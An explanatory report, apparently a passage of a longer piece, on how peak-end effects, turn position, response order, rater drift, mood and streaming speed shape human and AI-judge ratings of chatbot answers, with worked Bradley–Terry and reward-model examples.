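The influence of the peak and end reactions is hard to separate from that of the average reaction because the average includes them, and people who enjoy one moment of an experience tend to enjoy the others. Suppose reactions to the six sentences of an answer vary equally, and any two have a correlation of 0.5. The average of any two sentences chosen in advance would then have a correlation of 0.88 with the average of all six. A rater who weighed every sentence equally would therefore appear to rely heavily on those two.

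The similar correlations don't show that people average their reactions, either. For the same reason, someone who remembers only the peak and the end will often give a rating close to the average. To tell the rules apart, researchers need answers whose reactions have the same average but different endings, such as the two about bread. With existing data, they can test whether adding the peak and end to a model that includes the average improves its predictions.

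*If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) tested for peak and end effects in daily life. Across four samples, 1,889 people each reported their well-being about 70 times. Peaks and ends disproportionately influenced their later judgments of the whole period, so the effect isn't confined to laboratories.

The size of the peak-end effect depended on whether the final question was global or more specific, and on whether the researchers defined a peak or an end as a single moment, a day or a week. Evaluators of AI must also decide whether the "end" of an answer is its last sentence or its last paragraph. Raters may weight that ending differently when asked "How good was this?" than when asked "How clear was this?" Randomly assigning raters to one question or the other would show whether the wording matters.

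### From turns to conversations

Conversations with chatbots raise the same problem on a larger scale, because a user may like some replies and dislike others. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), each online worker chatted with one of four chatbots for six turns. After each reply, the worker marked whether it was engaging, human-like or interesting. At the end, they rated the chatbot on the same qualities from 1 to 5.

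The researchers then estimated how much each turn contributed to the final rating. Later turns generally counted for more, which Smith and colleagues interpret as a possible recency bias. But the low weight of the opening turns may be reasonable, because the worker always began with "Hi!" and these turns were typically greetings and pleasantries, which tell the worker little about a chatbot.

In other parts of the study, workers compared two chatbots directly. Some chose between two replies at every turn and continued the conversation from the one they chose. Others read two finished conversations and chose between them. Smith and colleagues expected one chatbot to beat each of its rivals, and measured how often it did:

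| How the rival differed | Won more turns | Won on the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| No training on conversations | 93% | 70% |
| No minimum length for replies | 74% | 77% |
| Far smaller model | 49% | 56% |

Having raters choose the better reply at every turn worked best for detecting the difference between the chatbot and a model with no training on conversations. Smith and colleagues suggest that this model's replies often made little sense in context, which was obvious to someone in the middle of the chat. Part of the gap comes from scoring each conversation by which model won the most turns, but the chatbot still won 82% of individual turns after the greeting. Comparing whole conversations was slightly better for detecting the other differences, such as reply length, which becomes clearer over several turns.

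When the same workers rated both the individual turns and the whole conversation, the best combination of the two revealed differences between chatbots slightly sooner than the whole-conversation ratings did alone. The test did not measure whether the replies were correct.

Other studies from the same period differ on which turns matter most. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022) had 32 online workers judge 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. The workers treated the recommender as an automated system. They rated three of its replies and then the whole conversation, and could not go back.

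A successful suggestion in the final turn influenced the overall impression more than the turns before it. One worker explained a rating by saying the system "finally recommends a good movie at the very end". Ratings of whether the task had been completed correlated at 0.83 with the overall impression, compared with 0.56 for the relevance of individual replies. Adding the ratings of replies to four ratings of the whole conversation raised the share of variation explained only from 82.5% to 84.4%.

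Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022) found the opposite pattern in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*. In their study, 51 people put their own questions to a search service, where other people looked up the answers and played the part of the AI. The users rated every turn and then the whole conversation. The researchers could better predict which of two conversations the same user had rated higher when they gave the ratings of early turns more weight.

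Weighting the turn ratings by position improved accuracy only slightly, from 86.3% to 87.4% with the users' own ratings and from 64.6% to 67.1% with outsiders' ratings of the same turns. Chu and colleagues point out that users had to rate every turn before rating the whole conversation, which encouraged them to base the overall rating on the scores they had just given. The conversations averaged only about three replies, so there was little room for a late reply to make up for a bad start.

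These studies involved early chatbots or people standing in for machines. Researchers have since collected turn ratings for assistants based on large language models. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 6,474 replies that 90 people had rated from 1 to 5 while planning recipes, gifts, trips and courses of study. Its AI judge learned each person's preferences from their ratings on other kinds of task, then predicted their ratings of new replies.

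The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.37 with users' ratings, compared with 0.11 to 0.16 for AI judges that knew nothing about the person. But a much simpler method that reused a person's scores from similar past cases reached 0.35, so most of the gain may come from knowing how a person tends to rate. This is a problem when combining turn ratings from different people, since a 4 from a generous rater may mean less than a 4 from a strict one.

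Wang and colleagues argue that a few key turns may dominate a user's experience and that an overall rating can hide them. However, they tested how well ratings of single replies could be predicted and didn't measure how much each reply contributed to the overall rating of the conversation. The direction of the effect in conversations with current assistants is still uncertain.

### Whether extra weight on the end is a mistake

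An ideal reasoner reaches the same conclusion regardless of the order in which the evidence arrives. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* shows how people can fall short of this by giving too little weight to what they already believed, so that the last piece of evidence sways them too much. By this standard, a rater who scores the two bread answers differently for correctness has made a mistake, because both make the same six claims.

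The turns of a conversation are seldom interchangeable. If a user asks for a film and gets three unsuitable suggestions, a good fourth one still solves the problem. The last turn may deserve extra weight because it shows whether the task was finished. *Learning Myopia* reports that people adapted the weight they gave to recent outcomes when researchers made the outcomes of successive trials depend on each other.

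Users also decide when to stop, which makes the last turn different from the others. Chu and colleagues modelled this decision by assuming that users continue only if they are still patient and not yet satisfied:

P(continue) = P(still patient) × (1 − P(satisfied))

A conversation can end because the user is satisfied or because they run out of patience. If a user has a 90% chance of still being patient and a 30% chance of being satisfied, the chance that they continue is 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%. A model based on this idea used outsiders' ratings of each turn to predict which conversation a user preferred. Its accuracy was 70.1%, slightly better than the 69.6% of the best method that only weighted and adjusted the ratings.

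Task completion can't explain every case in which later reactions count more toward the overall rating. The workers in Smith and colleagues' study were making casual conversation and had no task to finish, so their ratings are better evidence of recency bias, though the problem with greetings remains. The film study is harder to interpret. About 64% of the conversations that workers called inefficient still received satisfactory ratings, which could mean that a late success made them forget the delay or that they cared only about getting a film.

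A controlled comparison could separate these explanations. One recommender makes three poor suggestions and then a good one, while a second makes the same suggestions but starts with the good one. Both find the film, but the second wastes less of the user's time. If raters still prefer the recommender that succeeded last, they are giving the ending more weight than task completion justifies.

### Three hard cases

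A rule may describe how people rate and still be a poor way to judge an answer. The table illustrates this for three kinds of answer, using invented reactions on the same scale from −3 to +3. The last column adds a fourth rule, under which an answer's score is its lowest reaction.

| Answer | Reactions | Average | Peak-end | Running rating | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow opening that pays off | −1, −1, −1, 0, +1, +3 | 0.17 | 3 | 1.27 | −1 |
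| Early error, later corrected | +1, −3, +1, +1, +2, +1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.99 | −3 |
| Proof with a false step, noticed | +2, +2, +2, −3, +2, +2 | 1.17 | −0.5 | 1.19 | −3 |
| The same proof, step not noticed | +2, +2, +2, +2, +2, +2 | 2 | 2 | 1.91 | +2 |

The slow opening might explain how gluten works before the response diagnoses what went wrong with the loaf. If the reader needs that explanation to understand the diagnosis, the dull sentences helped produce the +3, and the average of 0.17 is too low. If the diagnosis would have been just as clear without it, the opening wasted the reader's time, and a peak-end score of 3 doesn't reflect that. The reactions are the same in both cases, so an evaluator also has to know what the opening contributed.

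Suppose the answer with the corrected error tells the reader to dissolve yeast in boiling water, then explains that boiling water kills yeast and recommends lukewarm water instead. Someone who reads to the end before baking gets good advice, so the running rating of 0.99 fits. But someone who follows each step as they read it will have killed the yeast before they reach the correction, so the peak-end score of −1 fits better for them.

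How much the correction helps may depend on the reason given for it. Adelman's *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing* describes research in which air defence officers drew different conclusions from the same information when its order changed. The officers gave more weight to early information when they could explain away the latest report, and to the latest report when they could not. A reader could similarly dismiss a second water temperature as a slip if it came without explanation, but would find it harder to ignore a statement that boiling water kills yeast.

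Readers who know nothing about yeast might like the instruction to use boiling water and feel annoyed only when the answer contradicts it. Their low reaction would then fall on the sentence that fixed the error, and a developer who trusted the record would remove the correction instead of the error.

One false step invalidates a proof. Yet even when the reader notices the mistake, the proof gets a higher average than the slow opening or the corrected error, because its five fluent steps outweigh the false one. Using the lowest reaction avoids this, but it gives the proof and the corrected error the same rating, −3. If the reader misses the false step, no way of combining the reactions can account for it.

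### Sentence scores from a running total

Developers would like to know which sentences deserve credit for a good answer, but most of their data consists of preference labels for whole responses. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, trained a reward model to estimate a score for each sentence from those labels. The model scores the response up to the end of each sentence, and the sentence's score is the change it makes to this running total:

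score of sentence i = total after sentence i − total before sentence i

The bread calculation shows what such scores look like if the running rating stands in for the model's total:

| Sentence | Change in strong-opening answer | Change in strong-ending answer |
|---|---|---|
| Test the yeast | +0.80 | +0.44 |
| Leave the dough somewhere warm | +0.48 | +0.73 |
| Weigh the salt | −0.11 | +0.55 |
| Wholemeal rises less | −0.47 | +0.26 |
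| Many factors matter | −0.68 | −0.24 |
| Experienced bakers rarely have this problem | −0.41 | −0.40 |
| Sum | −0.39 | 1.34 |

The rater gives the salt advice +1 in both answers, but the advice lowers one answer's total and raises the other's. A sentence's score therefore depends on what came before it, unlike a reaction to the sentence alone. This can be useful, since repeated advice should score lower the second time, but it can also penalise a sound sentence for following a better one.

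If every sentence has the same weight, adding up the changes leaves only the final total minus the total before the response began, because the intermediate totals cancel. The model is then an ordinary reward model for whole responses, and the preference labels provide no information about the intermediate totals.

Qiu and colleagues avoid this by letting the model learn a weight for each sentence. Suppose the total starts at 0 and is 1, 0.5 and 2 after the first, second and third sentences, so the changes are +1, −0.5 and +1.5. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the response scores 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0. If the totals were 1.5, 1.5 and 2 instead, the changes would be +1.5, 0 and +0.5, and the score would be 0.6. With equal weights of a third, the score would be 0.67 in both cases.

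The researchers designed the weights to be larger where the text so far is closer in meaning to the full response. This design could favour later sentences, because a partial response usually gets closer to the full one as it grows, but the model learns the actual weights from the labels. If the labellers gave endings too much weight, the model could learn to do the same.

On RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the preferred response, the sentence-level model did 2.7% better on average than one that scored only whole responses. Qiu and colleagues also used the sentence-level model to train a chatbot, rewarding the chatbot at the end of each sentence rather than only at the end of the response. This chatbot beat the alternatives on AlpacaEval, where another AI model judged responses to 805 prompts.

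These results show that sentence scores can help predict preferences and train a chatbot, but the model infers those scores from people's choices between whole responses, not from reactions to individual sentences. Researchers could test whether it gives credit to the right sentences by comparing its scores with readers' reported reactions to each sentence, or by inserting an error and checking whether the total falls at that point.

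Process reward models, which developers often use to improve mathematical reasoning, learn from labels for the individual steps of a solution. People or automated searches mark whether each step is correct, which takes much more work and is difficult for tasks without a clear standard of correctness. If most raters overlook the false step in the fluent proof and prefer that proof anyway, training on their choices won't teach a model to lower its total at that step, but a checker who labels each step has to decide whether that one is true.

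## How the order of responses changes ratings

A rater who scores the two bread answers in the middle of a long session reads one of them first, has just scored something else, and may have been scoring for an hour. Each of these facts can change the scores while the text stays the same:

| Effect | What the rating depends on | Result when a rater compares two responses |
|---|---|---|
| Position within a pair | Whether the response comes first or second | One position wins too often |
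| Contrast | How good the previous item was | The gap between the responses grows |
| Drift | How many items the rater has already scored | Both scores move together, so the winner seldom changes |

One explanation for position effects is that people comparing a new item with an earlier one give more weight to the new item's features. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya (2017), in *Order effects in the results of song contests*, trace this idea to the psychologist Tversky. It implies that the second response has an advantage when each response makes a good point the other lacks, and a disadvantage when each has a fault the other lacks. Evaluators could test this by checking whether an advantage for the second response reverses when both responses are poor.

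Contrast doesn't favour either position. Suppose one response deserves 60 out of 100 and another deserves 40, and contrast pushes the score of whichever is rated second away from the first by a tenth of the gap. The scores are 60 and 38 if the better response comes first, and 40 and 62 if the worse one does, so the better response leads by 22 points in either order.

Ratings can drift over a session because raters may hold back extreme scores until they know what range to expect, become more generous as the task gets easier, or tire and notice less.

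### Text and speech in sequence

Broukhim and colleagues measured position and drift in the same experiment, in which 94 people rated responses to 100 prompts as text or speech. In speech, the second response scored about 2.6 points higher on the 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 4.7). The estimate for text was about 3.1 points, and the difference between the two estimates is well within the margin of error.

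This 2.6-point advantage is small compared with most preferences. When raters chose a winner, their scores for the two responses differed by an average of 28 points in speech and 42 in text. When they declared a tie, the average gap was 3 to 4 points. The advantage can therefore decide a close comparison, but it will rarely reverse a strong preference.

Listeners could replay the first clip after hearing the second, and did so in 23% of speech trials, but the second response still had an advantage overall. Sound quality explained little of this advantage, which fell only from 2.6 to 2.3 points in speech when the researchers adjusted for each listener's rating of the audio.

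Ratings didn't drift detectably over the 20 conversations. The margin of error for speech allows a rise or fall of about 3.5 points between the first conversation and the last, so the experiment rules out only a large drift.

Longer responses got higher ratings whether people read or listened to them, but the same increase in length raised ratings about 40% more in text. Broukhim and colleagues suggest that listeners can't skim a response or see its size at a glance. When a prompt asked for an interesting fact about fish, readers preferred a response with three facts (82 against 48), while listeners preferred one with a single fact (91 against 58). One listener complained that the longer response "went off course".

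The text and speech panels agreed on the better response for 53 of the 100 prompts, and two panels choosing at random would agree on about 50.

### What unreliable ratings can show

A single rating in this experiment had a reliability of 0.31 for speech and 0.24 for text, so about a quarter of the variation in text ratings came from differences between responses. The rest came from some raters being more generous than others and from unexplained variation. Averaging the ratings from about nine raters raised reliability to 0.81 for speech and 0.74 for text.

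The experiment could detect a 2.6-point effect because it averaged about 3,600 ratings, but one person's ratings would hardly reveal it. On a subset of the prompts, the unexplained part of a rating had a standard deviation of about 19 points in speech and 22 in text. If this unexplained variation is independent between ratings and follows a bell curve, a rater would score the second of two equally good responses higher about 54% of the time.

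Low reliability also makes the 53% agreement between text and speech hard to interpret. It has to be compared with how often two panels agree when both read text or both listen. On a subset of 30 prompts, the researchers randomly split each mode's raters in half, and the two halves chose the same winner 54% of the time in text and 56% in speech. Since these rates are so close to 53%, that figure is weak evidence that speech changes which response people prefer.

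This comparison probably understates how often two full panels would agree, because each half had only four or five raters and ratings of these 30 prompts were less reliable than ratings of the full set. A statistical model of the preferences provides better evidence that the mode matters, since it fitted significantly better when the effect of speech could vary from prompt to prompt. The fish responses fit this pattern, but they showed the largest disagreement of all 100 prompts, and chance tends to exaggerate the most extreme case.

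A panel's ratings can be fairly reliable overall without reliably showing which of two responses to a prompt is the winner. The reliability figures cover all 200 responses and include differences between prompts, whereas the winner depends only on the gap between two responses to the same prompt. One rater's scores matched the full panel's winner on about 60% of prompts, even though the panel included that rater. A developer who buys one label per pair therefore gets a noisy record of what a panel would prefer, whatever order the responses appear in.

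### Adding an order term

The Bradley–Terry model can include an order effect. The formula is simplest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that the second response wins divided by the chance that the first wins:

log-odds(second preferred) = q(second) − q(first) + b

The order term b is positive if raters favour the second response and negative if they favour the first. When two responses are equal, their scores cancel and b alone determines how often the second wins. If it wins 52.55% of the time, b is log(0.5255 / 0.4745), or about 0.10.

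That percentage is based on Nvidia's 2024 HelpSteer2-Preference dataset, for which Wang and colleagues reported a position difference of 5.1%. The panels preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of all tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%, a gap of 5.1 percentage points. In the other 21.9%, the annotators' combined preference rounded to zero. If every task had a winner and the gap stayed the same, Response 2 would win 52.55% of the time. If we leave out the undecided tasks instead, it wins 53.3%, which makes b about 0.13.

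Either value is an effect of order only if the two sets of responses were equally good. Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have supplied more of the second responses. Annotators' separate helpfulness scores also favoured Response 2, by 5.4 points, but annotators saw both responses when they gave them, so the same bias could have affected the scores. Slight preferences account for 3.7 of the 5.1 points. A small bias towards the second response would produce this pattern, but so would second responses that were slightly better.

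A more recent dataset leans the other way. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found that annotators chose Response A over Response B in 58–64% of decided cases on every criterion except safety. The mix of models in each position could also explain this. To measure b directly, evaluators should randomize which response comes first. Even then, they would need about 3,000 decisions on equally good pairs to have a good chance of telling 52.55% from 50%.

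### Swapping the order

Evaluators can separate the effect of content from the effect of order by presenting the same pair both ways. Suppose response A is better than response B by 0.5 on the Bradley–Terry scale, and b is 0.10:

| Order | Log-odds that A wins | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| B first, A second | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 | 65% |
| A first, B second | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 60% |

The content part is half the sum of the two log-odds, (0.6 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.5, and the order part is half their difference, (0.6 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.1.

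*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) describes how misleading an evaluation can be when it doesn't vary the order of replies. Kirin trained a small network to predict, from a language model's internal states, which of two replies people preferred. An early test always placed the preferred reply first, and the network appeared to be right 94.9% of the time. When the replies were swapped, its accuracy fell to 19.2%. In about three-quarters of pairs, it favoured the first reply in both orders. When Kirin used only the part of its scores that depended on the replies' content, accuracy was 64.7%.

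A remedy that needs fewer ratings is to show each pair once, in random order. Each response then comes second about half the time, so neither gains on average. But individual labels don't become more accurate, because each rater still saw the pair in one order. In the example above, a vote for A was still slightly more or less likely than it should have been, and randomising doesn't identify which votes the order changed.

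Randomizing the order can also make a preference look weaker than it is when the order effect is large. Suppose A leads B by 1, so that it would win 73.1% of the time without an order effect. With an order effect b of 2, A wins 95% of the time in one order and 27% in the other, for an average of only 61%. With b at 0.10, A wins 75.0% of the time in one order and 71.1% in the other, and the average is still 73.1%. An order effect as small as the one in the Nvidia data therefore barely changes the average.

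Evaluators can avoid this distortion by recording the reading order and estimating b along with the response scores. They can't do this with Arena's votes, which don't include the reading order.

Judging a pair of responses in both orders is harder for people than for AI models. A person may remember the earlier verdict, while a model can judge the pair again with no memory of the first attempt. Using different people for each order avoids this, but differences between those people can then affect the ratings. With human raters, estimating one order effect across many pairs is more practical than estimating a separate effect for each pair.

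Broukhim and colleagues recommend collecting scores rather than only choices when raters hear responses in sequence. A developer could then subtract 2.6 points from the score of each second response. This would correct the average but overcorrect for raters who weren't affected by order and undercorrect for those who were strongly affected.

### Position effects in AI judges

Developers often have AI models compare responses in place of people. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve such judges on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, using both orders. Their position score is +1 if a judge always chooses the first response and −1 if it always chooses the second:

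| Judge | Position score | Verdicts unchanged after swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.48 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.24 | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.16 | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.01 | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 87% |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.01 | 68% |
| GPT-5 | −0.07 | 83% |

A judge with a score near zero can still be inconsistent. Qwen3-32B favoured neither position on average but changed about a third of its verdicts when the two responses swapped positions. Each judge gave only one verdict per order, so random variation may explain some of these changes.

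*Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 AI judges and measured how far the first response's share of wins was from 50%. The difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, and was largest in small and inexpensive models. The comparable figure for Nvidia's human annotators is about 3 points, if order explains the whole difference.

The best recent automated judges are even less affected by the order of responses. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias, by its criterion, in any of the five language models from 2026, but did find it in eight "typed decision models", another kind of automated judge.

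Other evidence from 2026 suggests that position bias still depends on the model and the task. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates an order term for each judge from pairs of text summaries shown in both orders. The term was close to zero for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders 794 times and the first in both orders once. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second position on these summaries, although it favoured the first in the tests by Mikhailov and colleagues. An order term estimated on one task can therefore have the wrong sign on another.

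Order can matter more when a comparison is difficult. In *AudioJudge* (2025), an audio model's position bias grew as the difference in quality between two speech clips shrank. In *Tampered ML* (2026), researchers asked models to choose between an original machine-learning study design and a version with a planted flaw. Capable models often chose correctly in one order but not in the other. When Claude Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, it identified the flaw in its explanation 92% of the time, so few of these correct choices were lucky guesses. The order seems to have affected whether the model noticed the flaw.

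*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) separates choices that stay the same when the two options swap places from choices that follow position. In the median test run, choices followed position on 40% of items. The figure was 72% for Llama 3.1 70B's choices about product descriptions it had written itself. Llama chose its own text in 83% of the choices that stayed the same after a swap, but in only 63% of all choices. When position has a large effect, averaging the two orders weakens the measured preference in this way.

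### Contrast with the item just rated

Randomising the order within a pair does not control for the item rated before it. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) tested whether an online worker's label depended on their previous one, after controlling for the correct answer. In one task, workers decided whether one sentence followed from another. Among workers who did not give every item the same label, the odds of answering "true" were about 17% lower after a "true" than after a "false". In another task, workers decided which of two events came first, and the odds of repeating a label were about 40% lower.

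Contrast could explain this, because a clear "true" may make the next case look weaker. The gambler's fallacy could also explain it, if workers expect the two labels to alternate and so are reluctant to repeat one. Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying how clear the previous case is while keeping its correct label the same. A contrast effect should grow as the previous case becomes clearer, while the gambler's fallacy should have the same effect throughout because it depends only on the label.

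When workers scored translations on a 100-point slider, the effect was reversed, and scores moved slightly towards the previous score, a pattern called assimilation. Mathur and colleagues suggest that workers start from their last score and adjust. The effect shrank by about two-thirds between the first and last third of a 100-item set, perhaps because workers had settled on how to use the scale.

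Hiring more workers didn't solve the problem, because everyone saw the translations in the same order. Translations that followed a high-scoring one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one. The difference was still 0.12 after averaging 15 workers' scores. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order, so that these errors tend to cancel out. Comparisons of whole translation systems were already fairly safe from this bias, since each system's outputs followed a mixture of good and bad items. But the bias did affect the scores of individual translations, which developers use to train automatic scorers.

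Raters sometimes notice that order affects their scores. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported giving a text a lower subjectivity score if it followed several highly subjective ones. Someone rating chatbot answers might similarly mark down an ordinary answer after three excellent ones.

### Drift over a session

Music and sports juries have much longer records of sequential judging. *Save the last dance for me* (Bruine de Bruin, 2005) found that later performers got higher ratings in the Eurovision Song Contest and in figure skating. In Eurovision, the pattern was similar whether judges scored each act straight away or waited until the end.

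Antipov and Pokryshevskaya found the same pattern in 12 years of the New Wave Song Contest, where performers draw lots for their position and judges hold up a score after each act. On a scale from 0 for last place to 100 for first place, the final performer was expected to finish about 19 points higher than the opening one. But running order explained only 3.5% of the variation in results. Later performers may also try harder after watching their rivals, which can't happen with chatbot responses that are already written.

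Going later doesn't always earn a higher rating, even from expert judges. *Serial Position Bias Among Experts* (Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego, 2025) found that judges on *The Great British Bake Off* favoured the first dish in blind tastings. Jury results also combine the effect of position with drift over time, because the contestants compete with one another and the judges gain experience during the contest.

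*Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* (Unkelbach and Memmert, 2014) describes experiments that isolate one cause of drift. Judges watched a single gymnastics routine and rated it bad, average or good. Those who expected to see eight routines chose "bad" or "good" 25% of the time, compared with 57% of those who expected only one. None of the judges had seen an earlier routine, so contrast with one can't explain the difference. Unkelbach and Memmert argue that judges save their extreme scores in case a better or worse routine follows, a process they call calibration.

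Calibration makes early scores less spread out without necessarily changing their average. In experiments with videos of oral exams, good performances never got an A when they came first but got one 11.5% of the time when they came fifth. Poor performances failed 22.4% of the time when they came first and 30.6% when they came fifth. Broukhim and colleagues tested for a change in the average rating, so their result doesn't rule out calibration. Someone could use their data to test whether the scores for good and bad responses moved further apart during the session.

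Average ratings can also rise because raters gain experience. O'Connor and Cheema found this effect in *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?* The Association for Psychological Science's *Ratings Rise Over Time Because They Feel Easier to Make* describes an experiment in which 168 students read one short story a day, in random order, for ten days over a two-week period. Ratings tended to rise with each story, although the students didn't think they were becoming more generous. The researchers suggest that people mistake the growing ease of rating for higher quality in the stories. Random order can't prevent this rise, but it stops one group of stories from benefiting more than another.

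Drift can also make raters report fewer problems. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 44,550 judgements of tweets in batches of 50. Annotators were 2.8 percentage points less likely to label the last tweet in a batch as hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to label it offensive. Fatigue or boredom may be the cause, but the study couldn't test this.

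Drift in raters' standards usually distorts comparisons less than absolute scores. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether examples of a rhetorical device in research papers were annoying. For recent papers, one annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days. Because the items came in random order, drift should have affected the different groups of papers about equally. If one panel rates a chatbot in March and another rates it in June, drift can affect the two sets of ratings differently.

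### If raters reacted while reading

Recording reactions during reading would probably weaken part of the position effect and strengthen the contrast effect. It might affect drift in the average rating differently from drift in the spread of ratings.

If raters favour the second response because they have partly forgotten the first, having them score the first as they read it, before they see the second, should reduce that advantage. The advantage may not disappear, because Eurovision judges who scored each act immediately still favoured later ones, and raters would still have read the first response before judging the second. Reactions recorded while text is still appearing could differ again, because the system rather than the reader sets the pace.

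If raters scored a response sentence by sentence, contrast and assimilation would have more chances to affect the ratings, because each score would directly follow another. Mathur and colleagues found no significant effect of the previous score among good workers who rated the emotions in news headlines. They suggest this may be because workers made six other ratings between one score for an emotion and the next. Raters who judged only one quality in each sentence would have no such gap between scores.

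In *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019), people rated recorded utterances as more pleasant on average when they heard them in their original order than in a random one. Earlier utterances can clarify later ones, so shuffling the sentences of a chatbot's answer would remove useful context along with any unwanted contrast.

Scoring each sentence would probably increase fatigue, because twenty conversations with two six-sentence responses each would require 240 scores instead of 40. The calibration effect could also be stronger at the start, because raters would have to commit to a score before seeing the rest of the answer. Unkelbach and Memmert cite preliminary evidence that waiting until the end of a series removes the effect. But raters would also get used to the scale within fewer conversations, so the effect might be limited to the first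 few. A practice round that covers the full range of quality could remove much of it.

Reading times don't depend on how people use a rating scale, but they drift too. In Broukhim and colleagues' experiment, raters became faster while their scores stayed stable. According to the researchers' model, the time spent on a text conversation fell by about 43% between the first and the twentieth. If raters took longer to read responses they disliked, an evaluator who ignored this practice effect would conclude that the later responses were better.

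## How feeling, tone and delivery change ratings

Raters can also score the same words differently because of how they feel. **Affect** is felt pleasantness or unpleasantness. It is integral when the answer's content causes it, such as amusement at a joke, and incidental when something else does, such as good news that morning or a noisy room. Raters may not be able to tell which kind they are feeling.

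### Feelings as information

In the 1980s the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed that people often judge something by how they feel while thinking about it. This shortcut works well if the thing they're judging caused the feeling. But people also rely on feelings that came from elsewhere, if they haven't noticed the real source.

In Schwarz and Clore's best-known study, from 1983, people interviewed by telephone on sunny days said they were more satisfied with their lives than people interviewed on rainy days. The difference disappeared when the interviewer began by asking about the weather, presumably because people then blamed the rain for their mood. Later studies with many more people have found little or no effect of weather on life satisfaction, so this result alone is weak support for the theory that people use their mood as information when they make judgments.

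Researchers could test the theory on people who rate AI responses by showing some raters a cheerful film clip and others a gloomy one, then reminding half of each group that the clip may have affected their mood. If Schwarz and Clore are right, the clip should change scores less among people who get the reminder. If the reminder makes no difference, mood may affect scores in another way, such as by making good points easier to notice.

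Like drift, a mood that lasts all session would distort absolute scores more than preference labels. A mood that starts partway through is more of a problem. If the first response irritates a rater, that irritation is integral to the first response but incidental to the second, which didn't cause it.

### When a feeling is part of quality

Even integral affect, the feeling that the response itself causes, can be poor evidence of quality. Suppose the answer about flat bread opens with "What a great question! You clearly have a baker's instincts." The flattery pleases the reader but doesn't improve the advice on yeast.

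Whether a feeling counts depends on what the person wanted:

| Request | Feeling | Does the feeling count towards quality? |
|---|---|---|
| A joke | Amusement | Yes, because a joke is meant to amuse |
| Comfort after a quarrel | Relief | Partly, because the reply may also change how the person sees the quarrel |
| An explanation | A sense of following it | Usually, although readers can be wrong about what they understand |
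| The right dose of a medicine | Confidence inspired by a firm tone | No |

Delivery is harder to classify because the speed at which text appears is part of the service but not of the text. Someone comparing how well models write should ignore it, while someone choosing a chatbot for a help desk may want to include it.

### The same text at two speeds

The French arena compar:IA provided an unplanned experiment on delivery. Chatbots normally stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it. In March 2026 the site began storing models' first answers to save money. When a visitor typed an opening prompt that the same model had recently answered, the site randomly either had the model write a new answer or replayed a stored one.

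The programmers wanted replays to look like streamed answers, so they divided the text into about fifteen pieces with short pauses between them, but the server cut the pauses short. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) report that the median replay took 0.3 seconds to appear in full, compared with 4.3 seconds for a new answer. Termignon and colleagues, who designed the arena, had expected faster answers to seem more fluent or reliable.

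Chen and colleagues analysed 1,005 votes that picked a winner. Within the same prompt, replaying an answer lowered its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 17 to 34). When a replayed answer competed with a streamed one, it won only 22% of these votes.

Replayed and new answers to the same prompt could differ in wording, so the researchers also examined 265 texts that had received decisive votes both as new answers and as replays. On average, a text won 57% of its decisive votes when visitors watched it stream and 29% when it appeared all at once.

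Voters could also attach labels to their choice, and many of these were about substance. The table shows how replaying an answer changed the use of three labels, in percentage points:

| Label | All replays | Same stored text |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | −21.0 | −23.2 |
| Superficial | +12.7 | +12.2 |
| Incorrect | +8.0 | +7.0 |

Displaying a text faster can't make it less correct, so we can't tell from the labels why voters preferred one answer. The same doubt applies to the reasons raters give in other studies. When one of CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators ticked "It states something that's factually wrong", the error may have caused the dislike, or the dislike may have made the annotator more likely to suspect an error.

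The size of the effect is easier to judge on the Bradley–Terry scale. The log-odds of winning are log(0.57 / 0.43) = 0.28 for streamed text and log(0.29 / 0.71) = −0.90 for replayed text, a gap of about 1.2. The order effect in the Nvidia data was only about 0.1. The figure of 1.2 is rough because the texts had different opponents, but it shows how delivery could reverse a result:

log-odds(A preferred) = q(A) − q(B) + 1.2 × (A streamed − B streamed)

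Here "streamed" is 1 for a streamed answer and 0 for a replay. If A is better by 0.5 and both answers stream, A wins 62% of the time. If A is a replay and B streams, the log-odds are 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, and A wins about a third of the time.

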